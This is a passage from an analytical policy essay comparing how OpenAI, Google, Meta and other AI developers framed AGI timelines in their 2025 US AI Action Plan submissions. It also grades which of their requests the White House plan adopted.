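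Lehane was vaguer in his interviews. When Brunswick Review (2025) asked him what to expect in the not-too-distant future, he compared the first ChatGPT to a ten-speed bicycle for the brain and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to an electric bike. He said a motorcycle was coming "in the near future", and eventually a flying fleet of them.

Lehane's letter links to one dated claim. For the idea that the world is at the doorstep of an "Intelligence Age", he cited Altman's September 2024 essay of that name. Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might exist "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 just under fourteen. Counted from the essay, that gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2038.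 The essay never mentions AGI, as the technology writer Siegler noticed, so the link leads to a loose date for something more advanced than AGI and none for AGI itself. Anthropic's citation of *Machines of Loving Grace* has a similar fault.

OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to be vague. According to TIME, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". TIME also describes an unpublished agreement under which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would lose access to the company's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. For that purpose, AGI reportedly meant a system able to earn $100 billion in profit for early investors. In "Three Observations", Altman defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", and said in a footnote that he wasn't reinterpreting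 the arrangement with Microsoft. Defining AGI and predicting its arrival in a signed letter to the government could have raised awkward questions about that contract. This is a guess, and Lehane may simply not have needed a date, because his argument was about China.

### The three scaling claims

The closest thing to a forecast in the letter is a list of three "scaling principles", which describe how AI improves and gets cheaper. The first two come almost word for word from "Three Observations".

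The first claim is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Those resources are training data and the computing power used both to train the model and to answer questions with it. Under this claim, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

Suppose, for example, that an intelligence score equaled ten times the base-10 logarithm of the dollars spent. The figures below are invented.

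| Resources | Score | Extra spending for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 90 | $0.9 billion |
| $10 billion | 100 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 110 | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | 120 | $900 billion |

Doubling the budget adds about 3 points at any level. If today's best model cost $1 billion and AGI meant a score of 110, developers would need to spend 100 times as much. That would take four years if budgets grew tenfold every two years, and ten years if they grew tenfold every five. If AGI meant a score of 120 instead, it would take six years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower one. Lehane didn't say what score would count as AGI or how fast spending would grow, so his first claim is equally compatible with AGI in 2029 and in 2040.

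He described the scaling laws behind the claim as "incredibly precise". The best-known scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, not how well it does a job. The letter gives no unit for intelligence, so it is unclear what precision would mean.

Taken alone, the logarithmic relationship is rather discouraging, because each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Lehane answered that the economic value of each step rises even faster, at a "super-exponential" rate. If every extra ten points multiplied a model's value by more than ten, spending ten times as much would remain worthwhile. He presented this as a belief and offered no evidence for it. It is an argument for investing, and the date of AGI would still depend on how long investors and governments kept accepting it.

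The second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in a year and $1 in three. This concerns how quickly a capability spreads once it exists, so it doesn't help predict when AGI will first appear. It is useful for planning labour policy, because an AGI that was at first too expensive to replace office workers might be cheap enough two years later.

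By the first claim, lower running costs could indirectly make a model more intelligent, because a company could let it work longer on each question for the same money. On the invented scale, a tenfold saving could add as many as ten points a year without a larger budget. This assumes that savings on existing capabilities would carry over to new ones, which Lehane did not argue.

His example was the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) of OpenAI's own models, which he said fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would have reduced the price only about 32-fold over eighteen months. OpenAI also sets this price itself, and TIME reported that the company was losing billions of dollars a year, so it may have been cutting prices faster than its costs were falling.

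The third claim, about benchmarks, is new to the letter and has the most bearing on AGI because it compares computers with people. Lehane wrote that computers had typically taken 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, a standard test of some ability, then five years, and then one or two. If that trend continued, computers would soon beat people at each new test almost immediately after its publication.

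A statistical problem makes the recent figure look better than it should. By March 2025, a benchmark introduced in early 2023 was only about two years old. If a computer had already beaten people at it, that had taken about two years at most, and if not, the time was still unknown. Averaging only the beaten benchmarks would therefore give a short interval even if progress had not sped up. Lehane named no benchmarks and gave no source, so readers can't check whether he allowed for this.

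Tests also favour tasks with answers that are easy to mark. A computer could beat people on many short tests before it could run a complicated project from start to finish, which is part of what people usually mean by AGI. Lehane saw "no reason" why the advances would stop in the near future. Altman had used almost the same words in February, but about investment, saying he saw no reason for its exponential growth to stop.

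### The requests, and what they rest on

The five chapters don't mention AGI, so Lehane never explicitly based a request on it, but competition with China is part of his case for all five. He explained the proposals the same way to Fox Business, whose article *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* gives no date for AGI. Some of the requests may still make more sense if AGI is near.

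OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Federal agencies would provide secure places to test models, check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards. Participating companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability. That protection would include preempting state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave California's bill SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

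He counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. He argued that such laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In a footnote, he acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the White House could support this request but not grant it.

The claim that AGI is near does little to support this proposal. If systems as capable as people were a few years away, it would be harder to defend letting developers decide whether to take part in testing. A supporter could reply that fifty sets of state rules would then slow the country down at the worst possible time, but Lehane made neither argument.

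**Chip exports.** OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but move many more countries into the top one. Countries could qualify by committing to democratic principles for AI and posing little risk of chip diversion. The government would drop its caps on how much computing power these countries could buy. The middle tier would shrink to countries that had failed to stop chips from reaching China or its partners. China and a few aligned countries would stay in the bottom tier, with no access.

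Much of this chapter reads like a sales plan. Lehane defined the "total addressable market" as everywhere except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that prefer to build on democratic AI. Winning those customers would matter for as long as the rivalry lasted, whatever happened with AGI, and the investments that tie a country to American suppliers take years.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed on the bottom tier. Lehane suggested that the government could extend controls to chips needed for large-scale inference (running finished models) and for reinforcement learning, which is close to Anthropic's case for restricting the H20. Only Anthropic gave a date for powerful AI, so a date was evidently not essential to making such a request. The near arrival of powerful AI would strengthen both companies' requests equally.

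OpenAI argued that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. The copyright chapter bases its case entirely on competition with China. Lehane warned that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Yet he asked the government only to discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, assess how much data those companies can get, release more of its own data, and weigh in on lawsuits where it saw important principles at risk. He did not ask for a new copyright law.

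On infrastructure, Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would go to CCP-backed ones if the United States was slow. He asked for public finance, including a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and government commitments to buy computing power. He proposed special economic zones with faster permits and exemptions from environmental review, and a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up approval of power lines, fiber and gas pipelines. He also wanted training for electricians and other trades, and a requirement that AI companies give computing power to public universities.

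The proposals in this chapter would take very different amounts of time to help. Lehane says a transmission line can take ten years or more. A new law might shorten that, but it would still mostly benefit a country that expected a long competition. He also proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put certain orders first in the queue, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. That would help within a year or two. If OpenAI had been planning around AGI by January 2029, it would probably have made more requests that could help that quickly. Unlike Anthropic, it gave no target in gigawatts and no year for reaching one.

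Security approval for a cloud service takes 12 to 18 months under FedRAMP, the main federal program, compared with one to three months in the commercial market, according to Lehane. He proposed a faster path, with a temporary waiver that could give agencies new AI tools about a year earlier. Possible criteria included being incorporated in the United States and having developed a model that ranks in the top 20 on a recognized evaluation. OpenAI would easily have met both. He also asked for quicker facility clearances, which companies need for classified work, and for money to build custom models for national security agencies.

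A fast timeline strengthens this request more than the other four. If AGI is two years away, an agency that spends 18 months approving a tool will be using an obsolete one when AGI arrives. But any rapid progress would have the same effect, and Lehane cited "the rapid pace of AI development" here rather than AGI.

### Criticism, and the case that the letter suited its audience

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticized the submission harshly and in detail in *OpenAI #11*. He accused OpenAI of "jingoistic propaganda" from the first paragraph on, and of seeking immunity from every kind of regulation while calling it freedom to innovate. He found the legal part incoherent because it went halfway towards something radical without a serious plan for carrying it out.

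He overstated part of this when he described the request as an exemption from all liability. Lehane asked for "liability protections" for companies in the partnership and specified only preemption of state rules on frontier model security. But "liability protections" is vague enough to cover far more, and a company that wanted a narrow exemption could have asked for one.

The criticism of the letter's warnings about DeepSeek is partly right. Lehane warned that the CCP could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that users gave up their privacy. thezvi objected that DeepSeek releases open models, so anyone can download a copy that the company can no longer alter, and run it without sending data to China. But that doesn't protect people who use DeepSeek's own service, and a developer could hide a back door in a model before releasing it. The letter doesn't clearly distinguish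 downloaded models from the company's service, so it overstates the danger to the businesses most likely to build on an open model.

His best argument is about copyright. He regarded OpenAI's position on fair use as defensible, though he preferred compulsory licensing with payment to creators, as radio stations pay for music. He called the claim that losing some training data would end the race "patently absurd". The letter's first scaling claim supports him. If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, a company that lost half its resources would fall by about 3 points on the invented scale, and losing half its data alone should lower it by no more than that. Books and journalism may be worth more to a model than their share of the data suggests, and a small loss could matter when the lead is narrow, as Lehane believed it was. Even so, the loss would be a setback, whereas Lehane had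 told officials that "America loses".

He did like several proposals, including faster approval for transmission lines, economic zones without the tax incentives, and digitizing paper government records. He asked whether the government would hide the digitized records from China, because data open to everyone gives American companies no particular advantage.

The letter also contains little about the dangers of AGI, which OpenAI describes as near. Lehane mentioned risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. TIME quotes a 2015 essay in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic also left out loss of control, but it did ask the government to build up its testing and be ready to require tests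 by law, whereas OpenAI proposed that oversight be optional.

The main defence, which thezvi credits to John Pressman, is that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay ahead, and OpenAI answered the question. This explains a good deal about the letter, which opens with a quotation from Trump's executive order about "America's global dominance" and has chapters that follow subjects on OSTP's list. On the day of filing, Lehane told Axios in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) that the conversation about AI had changed worldwide and that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". A deadline set by a rival suits that message better than a date for AGI, which might have led officials to ask what else could go wrong. Lehane was pleased with the plan that followed in July, judging by a LinkedIn post that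 the AI Now Institute quotes.

This is a much weaker defence of the letter's accuracy. The fact that its audience likes to hear about a race with China doesn't make the copyright warning true, and the source for 2030 is still missing. It also doesn't show which of the requests OpenAI would have made to a different audience. Eighteen months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state safety legislation until Congress acted.

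## The 2025 submissions of Google, Meta and other developers

Google filed on 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI. Its twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) mentions AGI once, on page 10, and gives no date for it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI also filed, and press accounts of their letters report no prediction about AGI. Anthropic therefore seems to have been the only large developer to give officials a year.

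### Google's one mention of AGI

Google wrote of "rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities, including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", but did not define the term. Progress toward AGI is compatible with its arrival in 2027 or in 2077, so this is an even weaker claim about timing than OpenAI's claim that AGI was near.

Google used the term AGI to introduce one of its requests, whereas OpenAI had kept it out of its own. Google wrote that advances in AI showed the need for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. It then asked the administration to identify which capabilities of the most advanced systems could threaten national security, and to work with industry on protocols, secure data-sharing and safeguards.

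Google also wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models itself in areas where it has unique expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for "responsible scaling", develop safety benchmarks and help a private testing industry grow. Anthropic had justified a similar request with test results from its own model and from DeepSeek's. Google cited no such results, so its case for testing depends more on how it expected AI to develop. This is the one place in the filing where the lack of a date for those developments matters much, because a date would have helped officials decide how quickly to build the testing capacity.

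The testing was also meant to help Google sell abroad. Under what Google called "home government" testing, a developer would have its model assessed in its own country. Other governments would accept the result, so companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market. Google summarised this principle as "test once, run everywhere". European or Asian officials would then have to rely on an American assessment of the systems they might worry about most, which would be a lot to ask of them if AGI were close.

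Google's blog post summarizing the filing mentioned protocols and benchmarks for the potential risks of frontier systems, but not AGI.

### Computing power and electricity instead of a date

Two trends in Google's filing could help a reader think about timing. Google wrote that the computing power needed to train models had "historically doubled every six months", and it expected the amount needed to run them to grow by orders of magnitude in the coming years. It gave no source for the doubling, but the figure, which amounts to fourfold growth a year, is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

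Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year, 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five. Estimating a date for AGI from this trend also requires knowing how much computing power AGI takes, and Google offered no figure. If it takes 100 times as much as the best model of March 2025 used, the trend would reach that level in about three years and four months, in mid-2028. If it takes 10,000 times as much, the trend would reach that level in late 2031. Both multiples are invented, and computing power may not be the main obstacle. The trend could also slow down, because each doubling costs more than the last and "historically" refers only to past growth.

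The other trend is a projection that the power demand of AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide from 2024 to 2026. Google took it from an article that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had published exactly one year before the filing. The period it covered was half over when Google filed, but Google didn't report whether demand had kept pace with the projection.

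Forty gigawatts worldwide over two years is about 1.7 gigawatts a month. Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would have required about 1.5 gigawatts a month in the United States alone. Google set no target, but called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. That claim is about building data centers and doesn't depend on whether AI ever matches human abilities.

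### What Google DeepMind published in the same weeks

Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, was much more forthcoming. On 2 April 2025, twenty days after the filing, it released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues. They said they were highly uncertain about when powerful AI systems would be developed, but found it "plausible" that this would happen by 2030.

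The paper also describes the system in question more clearly, as one that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a higher bar than matching a competent professional, and probably a lower one than matching the Nobel laureate in Anthropic's letter. Like Anthropic's letter, the paper gives a dated possibility rather than a forecast. Because the time available might be short, Shah and colleagues wanted safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly.

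Google's submission did not say when people at the company expected AGI, but officials could easily have found their views elsewhere. CNBC reported on 17 March, four days after the filing, that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In February, according to the New York Times, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff in a memo that the final race to AGI was under way.

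The documents also differ on risk. Shah and colleagues wrote about preventing severe harm, including harm on the scale of human extinction, from AGI that people deliberately misuse or that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google told OSTP that AI policymaking had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks". A person may consistently believe that future systems are dangerous and that current rules target the wrong things. But an official who read only the filing would not have guessed that the company was about to publish the paper.

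Several things could explain the missing date. OSTP didn't ask for one, although Anthropic gave one without being asked. Researchers planning safety work have to assume some timescale, while a policy team writing for a company with search, advertising and cloud businesses usually doesn't need one. The laboratory's uncertainty may have made a date seem unsuitable for an official document, but wording such as "plausible by 2030" would have conveyed that uncertainty. Lack of space is an unlikely reason because three pages were left unused.

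The companies may also have been writing with their audience in mind. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and concludes that the companies heeded it. By Platformer's count, "safety" appears once in Google's filing, once in OpenAI's and never in Meta's. Google's opening page quotes approvingly from the same speech, so its policy staff knew what Vance had said. This is consistent with the companies avoiding alarming subjects, but it doesn't prove that they did. A date for AGI also need not be alarming, since OpenAI presented the approach of AGI to the same officials as good news.

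The simplest explanation may be that most of Google's requests had nothing to gain from a date.

### Google's other requests

On energy, Google asked for permitting and transmission reform, government help in reducing the risk of investing in new kinds of power generation, better links between regional grids, and incentives for utilities to use existing equipment more efficiently. These measures would help any company with large data centers, regardless of when AGI is forecast to arrive.

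Google wanted "balanced" export controls. It supported the national security aims of the AI Diffusion Rule but feared that the rule would disproportionately burden American cloud providers such as itself. It left the details to a separate comment, due on 15 May. Anthropic wanted the rule tightened, but both companies wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Google suggested that the bureau use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. Anthropic's early date for AGI strengthened its case for controls, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 would likewise have made Google's position harder to defend.

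Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, and a national approach to privacy. This would require Congress to act, but Congress had struggled to pass any federal AI law, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The request has little to do with AGI. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase also wanted preemption, and a ride-hailing company or a bank can object to complying with fifty sets of rules without having a view on human-level AI.

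Google said that copyright, privacy and patent law could restrict access to training data. It defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, arguing that they let developers avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with rightsholders, and that training had no significant effect on those rightsholders. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, disagreed. Their submission, which Platformer quotes, called for AI companies to negotiate licences "just as every other industry does". Google's argument is about cost and convenience, and is much easier to believe than OpenAI's warning that America would lose the AI race without fair use.

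The most specialised request in Google's filing was to preserve inter partes review, a procedure in which a company can ask the patent office to reconsider a patent it has already granted. Google reported that US patent grants to China had grown by over 30% in a year, and that the office might be wrong in nearly 40% of cases involving software. The second figure comes from a study published in 2013, before the current boom in AI patents. The review process takes time, so a company that expected AGI within two years would have had little reason to devote part of a twelve-page letter to it.

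On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in developing or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. Developers would document how they trained a model and how people could oversee it, but would not be responsible for misuse by customers. Platformer objected that if someone created a new pathogen with a future version of Google's Gemini model, Google would escape responsibility because it hadn't known the person's plans. (The author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and co-founder of an AI startup, raised a related worry, quoted in TechTarget, that if a federal framework ignores safety, the decisions fall to the technology chiefs of the companies that buy AI. He called this a "big risk".

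Google's principle works reasonably well for a tool that does what its user tells it to, but less well for AGI. If a customer gives a system a goal and the system then acts by itself for a week, the customer controls very little of what happens, and the developer that trained it may have had more influence over its behaviour than anyone else. Applied consistently, the principle could then increase Google's liability. The filing doesn't cover this case, although it mentions progress toward AGI one page earlier.

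Google, like OpenAI, proposed faster security approval under FedRAMP for government purchases. It also wanted agencies to recognise one another's approvals, use several cloud and AI suppliers whose products work together, and resist "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". It did not name any company engaged in these practices, but it competes with Microsoft for government cloud and AI contracts. It recommended keeping existing limits on how national security agencies use AI, including minimum risk management practices for high-impact uses.

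Google favoured widely accepted technical standards over new legal definitions because standards can keep up with the technology more easily. It opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections. It also wanted American diplomats to resist foreign rules aimed mainly at US companies.

Google's view of AI is clearest in its section on jobs, where it assumed that people would go on working with AI as a tool. It expected "important shifts in the future of work" and asked for AI training in schools, retraining for workers and easier immigration for experts. It added that AI tools often help the least-skilled workers most. Anthropic assumed much larger changes when it asked for a study of the tax base.

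### Meta and open models

Most of Meta's filing argues for "open source" AI and for protecting the company's right to release models that anyone can download, according to Platformer, which obtained the document from Meta. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", says the restrictions in Meta's licence disqualify its models, and many people prefer to call them "open weights" models. Neither Platformer nor PYMNTS reports any statement in the filing about AGI or its timing, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced in January 2024 that the company aimed to build general intelligence and release it openly.

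Meta mainly asked the government not to restrict exports of open models. It wrote that such controls "would take the U.S. out of that race" with China, and that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would then set the world's standard. Platformer notes that Meta wanted this policy before DeepSeek was well known, and that Meta's filing leaves out the researchers who used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

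Meta's argument is strongest when American and Chinese models are about equally good. Restricting Llama would then keep little from China, which already has DeepSeek, and American companies would lose their influence abroad. The argument would mostly fail if one American company were about to build a model far better than its rivals', because publishing it would give that advantage to everyone, including the Chinese military, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Predicting that AGI was near would therefore have undermined Meta's main request. This is a reason to expect no such prediction in Meta's letter, which apparently contains none, but it doesn't establish why.

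Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training on publicly available data is fair use. This went further than OpenAI's request that the government weigh in on important lawsuits. The order would have shown where the administration stood, but it would not have bound American courts, which decide what counts as fair use. According to PYMNTS, Meta's remaining requests were for federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and for relief from differing state rules, which it said would raise costs and hold back innovation.

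### Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the missing xAI

Some developers were slower to publish their submissions. Two days after the deadline, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had released only a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, about the AI Diffusion Rule. The government published the comments online on 24 April, and PYMNTS then summarised the main requests from several companies.

Microsoft, which was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year, asked for a modernized electric grid, permits for data centers, and more domestic manufacturing of AI hardware and grid components. It also wanted access to publicly funded data for training, laws against deepfake fraud, and a national effort to teach people about AI.

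Amazon asked for international standards, practical AI training for workers, and faster approval of nuclear projects and transmission lines. It also wanted federal agencies to replace their own data centers with cloud services, which Amazon sells. The nuclear request suggests a long planning horizon. The two newest reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build, so a reactor started in 2025 would probably open well after the dates in Anthropic's letter. But restarting a closed plant is quicker, and AGI would still need electricity after it arrived, so the request is only weak evidence of when Amazon expected AGI.

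Like Meta, Mistral favored open models, and it warned that strict chip controls could drive innovation to other countries. It was the only one of these companies to ask for antitrust enforcement, of the kind the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already pursuing, to help smaller firms compete with the incumbents. Such cases are slow; the Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won its first ruling in August 2024. If AGI had been two years away, a new case would probably have been decided too late to affect who built it.

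PYMNTS began its entry on Anthropic with the forecast that AI might rival Nobel laureates as early as late 2026. It would probably also have reported a date from Microsoft or Amazon, so the lack of one in its summaries is modest evidence that those companies gave none. The summaries are much weaker evidence that the companies never mentioned AGI, because a journalist summarising dozens of letters could easily miss a brief mention. Even Google's own summary of its filing omitted the term.

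Two smaller developers of open models, IBM and Hugging Face, also replied, and both opened by discussing models that already existed. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), dated 28 February, six days before Anthropic's letter, begins by endorsing the administration's view that the right policies would "solidify" American leadership. Hugging Face filed on 14 March, and its summary, *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), argued that open systems make AI more efficient, reliable and secure.

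None of the press accounts mentions a filing by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Checking NITRD's archive of the responses would confirm whether it sent one. Musk had made bolder public predictions about dates than almost any other head of an AI company. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. He was also a senior adviser to the administration in March 2025, so he could give the White House his views without a public consultation.

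| Company | Form of claim | Exact words | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Progress toward AGI, without a date; trend without an endpoint | "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence"; training compute has "historically doubled every six months" | Energy and permits, balanced export controls, preemption, access to training data, limits on developer liability, faster procurement, voluntary testing and common standards |
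| Meta | None reported by Platformer or PYMNTS | None reported | No export controls on open models, fair use by executive order, federal use of open models, relief from differing state rules |
| Microsoft | None reported by PYMNTS | None reported | Grid and data center permits, public data for training, laws on deepfake fraud, AI education |
| Amazon | None reported by PYMNTS | None reported | Nuclear power and transmission, international standards, worker training, cloud services for agencies |
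| Mistral AI | None reported by PYMNTS | None reported | Support for open models, antitrust enforcement, lighter chip controls, international cooperation |
| xAI | No filing reported | None | None reported |

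## What the US AI Action Plan took from the submissions

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. The plan does not mention AGI or give a date for any future AI capability. Of 23 requests the large developers made in March on the main subjects, the White House adopted seven in full and six in part, and left out the other ten. Anthropic's requests were no more successful than those of companies that gave no date for future AI capabilities.

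### AGI in the plan's text

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) does not use the term AGI, or "powerful AI" in Anthropic's sense, in its introduction or any of its chapters. Readers can check the chapters by searching AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI laws and policies. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a Transformer newsletter article published the same week as the plan, noted that the document "conspicuously avoids" the subject.

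The plan's nearest equivalent to a timeline claim opens its section on testing frontier models. The White House wrote there that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", and gave cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples. The statement gives no date, and it concerns particular dangers, which a model could pose without having human-level ability in general.

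The Action Plan discusses future AI capabilities in two other passages, also without giving dates. It justifies secure military data centers partly by the "vastly expanded capabilities" that future AI could have. It also predicts that new breakthroughs may change what AI can do as much as large language models did.

Elsewhere the White House seems to have assumed slower change than Anthropic had. It promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It also blamed the slow adoption of AI on large organizations, especially in fields such as health care, rather than on a shortage of capable models. Officials who expected a country of geniuses by 2027 would probably have worried less that hospitals distrusted the tools of 2025. But the White House hedged by including in the plan retraining for workers displaced by AI and a new research office that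 would prepare scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

None of this shows that the drafters disbelieved the dates. Altman had given Trump a timeframe by phone in January, and talk of imminent AGI was not taboo among Republicans. Transformer quotes Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, as saying that by some estimates the "singularity" was 1,000 or 2,000 days away. (The word usually means the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control.) The White House may have seen no use for a date in a list of instructions to departments.

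### The requests and their grades

| Request | Made by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a federal body that tests frontier models for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | CAISI leads tests in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Check foreign models for back doors and malign influence | OpenAI | CAISI does both for adversaries' systems | Adopted |
| Protect companies that join the testing scheme from liability | OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
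| Set a common standard for what developers disclose about testing and security | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Restrict chips such as the H20 that are good at running models | Anthropic, OpenAI | General support for chip controls, with no chip named | Absent |
| Keep the AI Diffusion Rule but amend it | Anthropic, OpenAI, with different amendments | Nothing | Absent |
| Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more resources | Anthropic, Google | A new enforcement effort, but nothing on the bureau's budget | Adopted in part |
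| Control the components used to make advanced chips | OpenAI | New controls on manufacturing sub-systems | Adopted |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Make rivals' AI development an intelligence priority | Anthropic | Agencies prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Adopted |
| Share threat information with AI developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | A sharing center for critical infrastructure, and help for developers against theft | Adopted in part |
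| Write security standards for AI computing clusters | Anthropic | Standards for high-security data centers, meant for military and intelligence use | Adopted in part |
| Speed up security clearances | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
| Speed up permits for data centers and power | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Exemptions from environmental review and faster permits | Adopted |
| Use federal land for data centers and power plants | Anthropic | Agencies identify sites for both | Adopted |
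| Build 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No target in gigawatts and no year | Absent |
| Relieve developers of differing state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Limits on some federal funding for states with burdensome rules | Adopted in part |
| Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Absent |
| Leave open models free of export controls | Meta | Developers decide whether to release a model openly | Adopted |
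| Add AI to every suitable task in federal offices | Anthropic | Access to AI for all staff who could benefit, but no full inventory of tasks | Adopted in part |
| Speed up FedRAMP security approval | OpenAI, Google | Nothing on FedRAMP | Absent |
| Collect better statistics on AI at work | Anthropic | Studies based on existing data, and a new research office | Adopted in part |
| Examine how AI might change the tax base | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |

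No request earned "contradicted", though the grades cover only the plan's text, and the government had just reversed itself on the H20.

The developers had the most success on testing. Anthropic (2025) asked for national security tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the same phrase appears in the plan. The White House also told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and use more classified computing, both similar to requests in Anthropic's letter.

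AI testing under the plan is voluntary. Steptoe, a law firm, found that most of the plan's safety measures were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, although it expected some new national security rules to follow. The plan left out Anthropic's proposal to make testing a legal duty for developers if the evidence showed critical risks. It adopted the voluntary arrangement OpenAI wanted, but not the legal protection meant to reward companies for joining.

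The White House argued at length for denying chips to adversaries and then concentrated on enforcement. It asked agencies to explore features that reveal a chip's location, and to watch more closely for smuggling where the Bureau of Industry and Security has no officer. OpenAI had made a related proposal for partnerships to develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for security in countries where chips might be diverted. The location idea also had a sponsor in Congress, Senator Tom Cotton, who according to Transformer was soon using the passage to promote his Chip Security Act.

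Anthropic's requests on laboratory security mostly appear in the plan in altered form. Anthropic had asked for channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, modelled on the information-sharing centers that banks, utilities and other critical industries use. The plan proposes an AI center of that type, but for protecting infrastructure from AI-related threats. A separate and vaguer instruction covers the AI companies themselves, saying that defence and intelligence agencies would "collaborate" with developers against hackers and insiders. The proposed security standards appear under data centers for military and intelligence use. Commercial developers could adopt them, but the plan does not require them to.

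The energy chapter is the most favorable to industry. It recommends "categorical exclusions" for data centers, which would exempt work that normally does little harm from environmental review. OpenAI had requested these exemptions using the same legal term. The chapter also recommends making federal land available, considering a nationwide water permit, and expanding an existing fast-track process for large infrastructure projects. Google had asked for better use of existing power equipment, and the White House recommended upgrades that would carry more electricity along existing routes.

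The chapter is weaker on new power lines. It omits OpenAI's proposals for a National Transmission Highway Act and for using Title I of the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers to data centers first. The White House did recommend using Title III of the Defense Production Act, which funds production, for robotics and other manufacturing. The chapter also sets no energy target, so nobody will be able to tell in 2027 whether the government met its energy goal.

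The White House went only part of the way toward preempting state laws. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfere with its work. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Developers would still have to comply with every state's rules, including those on frontier models that preemption would have removed. The funding threat may not persuade the states that matter most to developers. Transformer reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signalled he would resist it.

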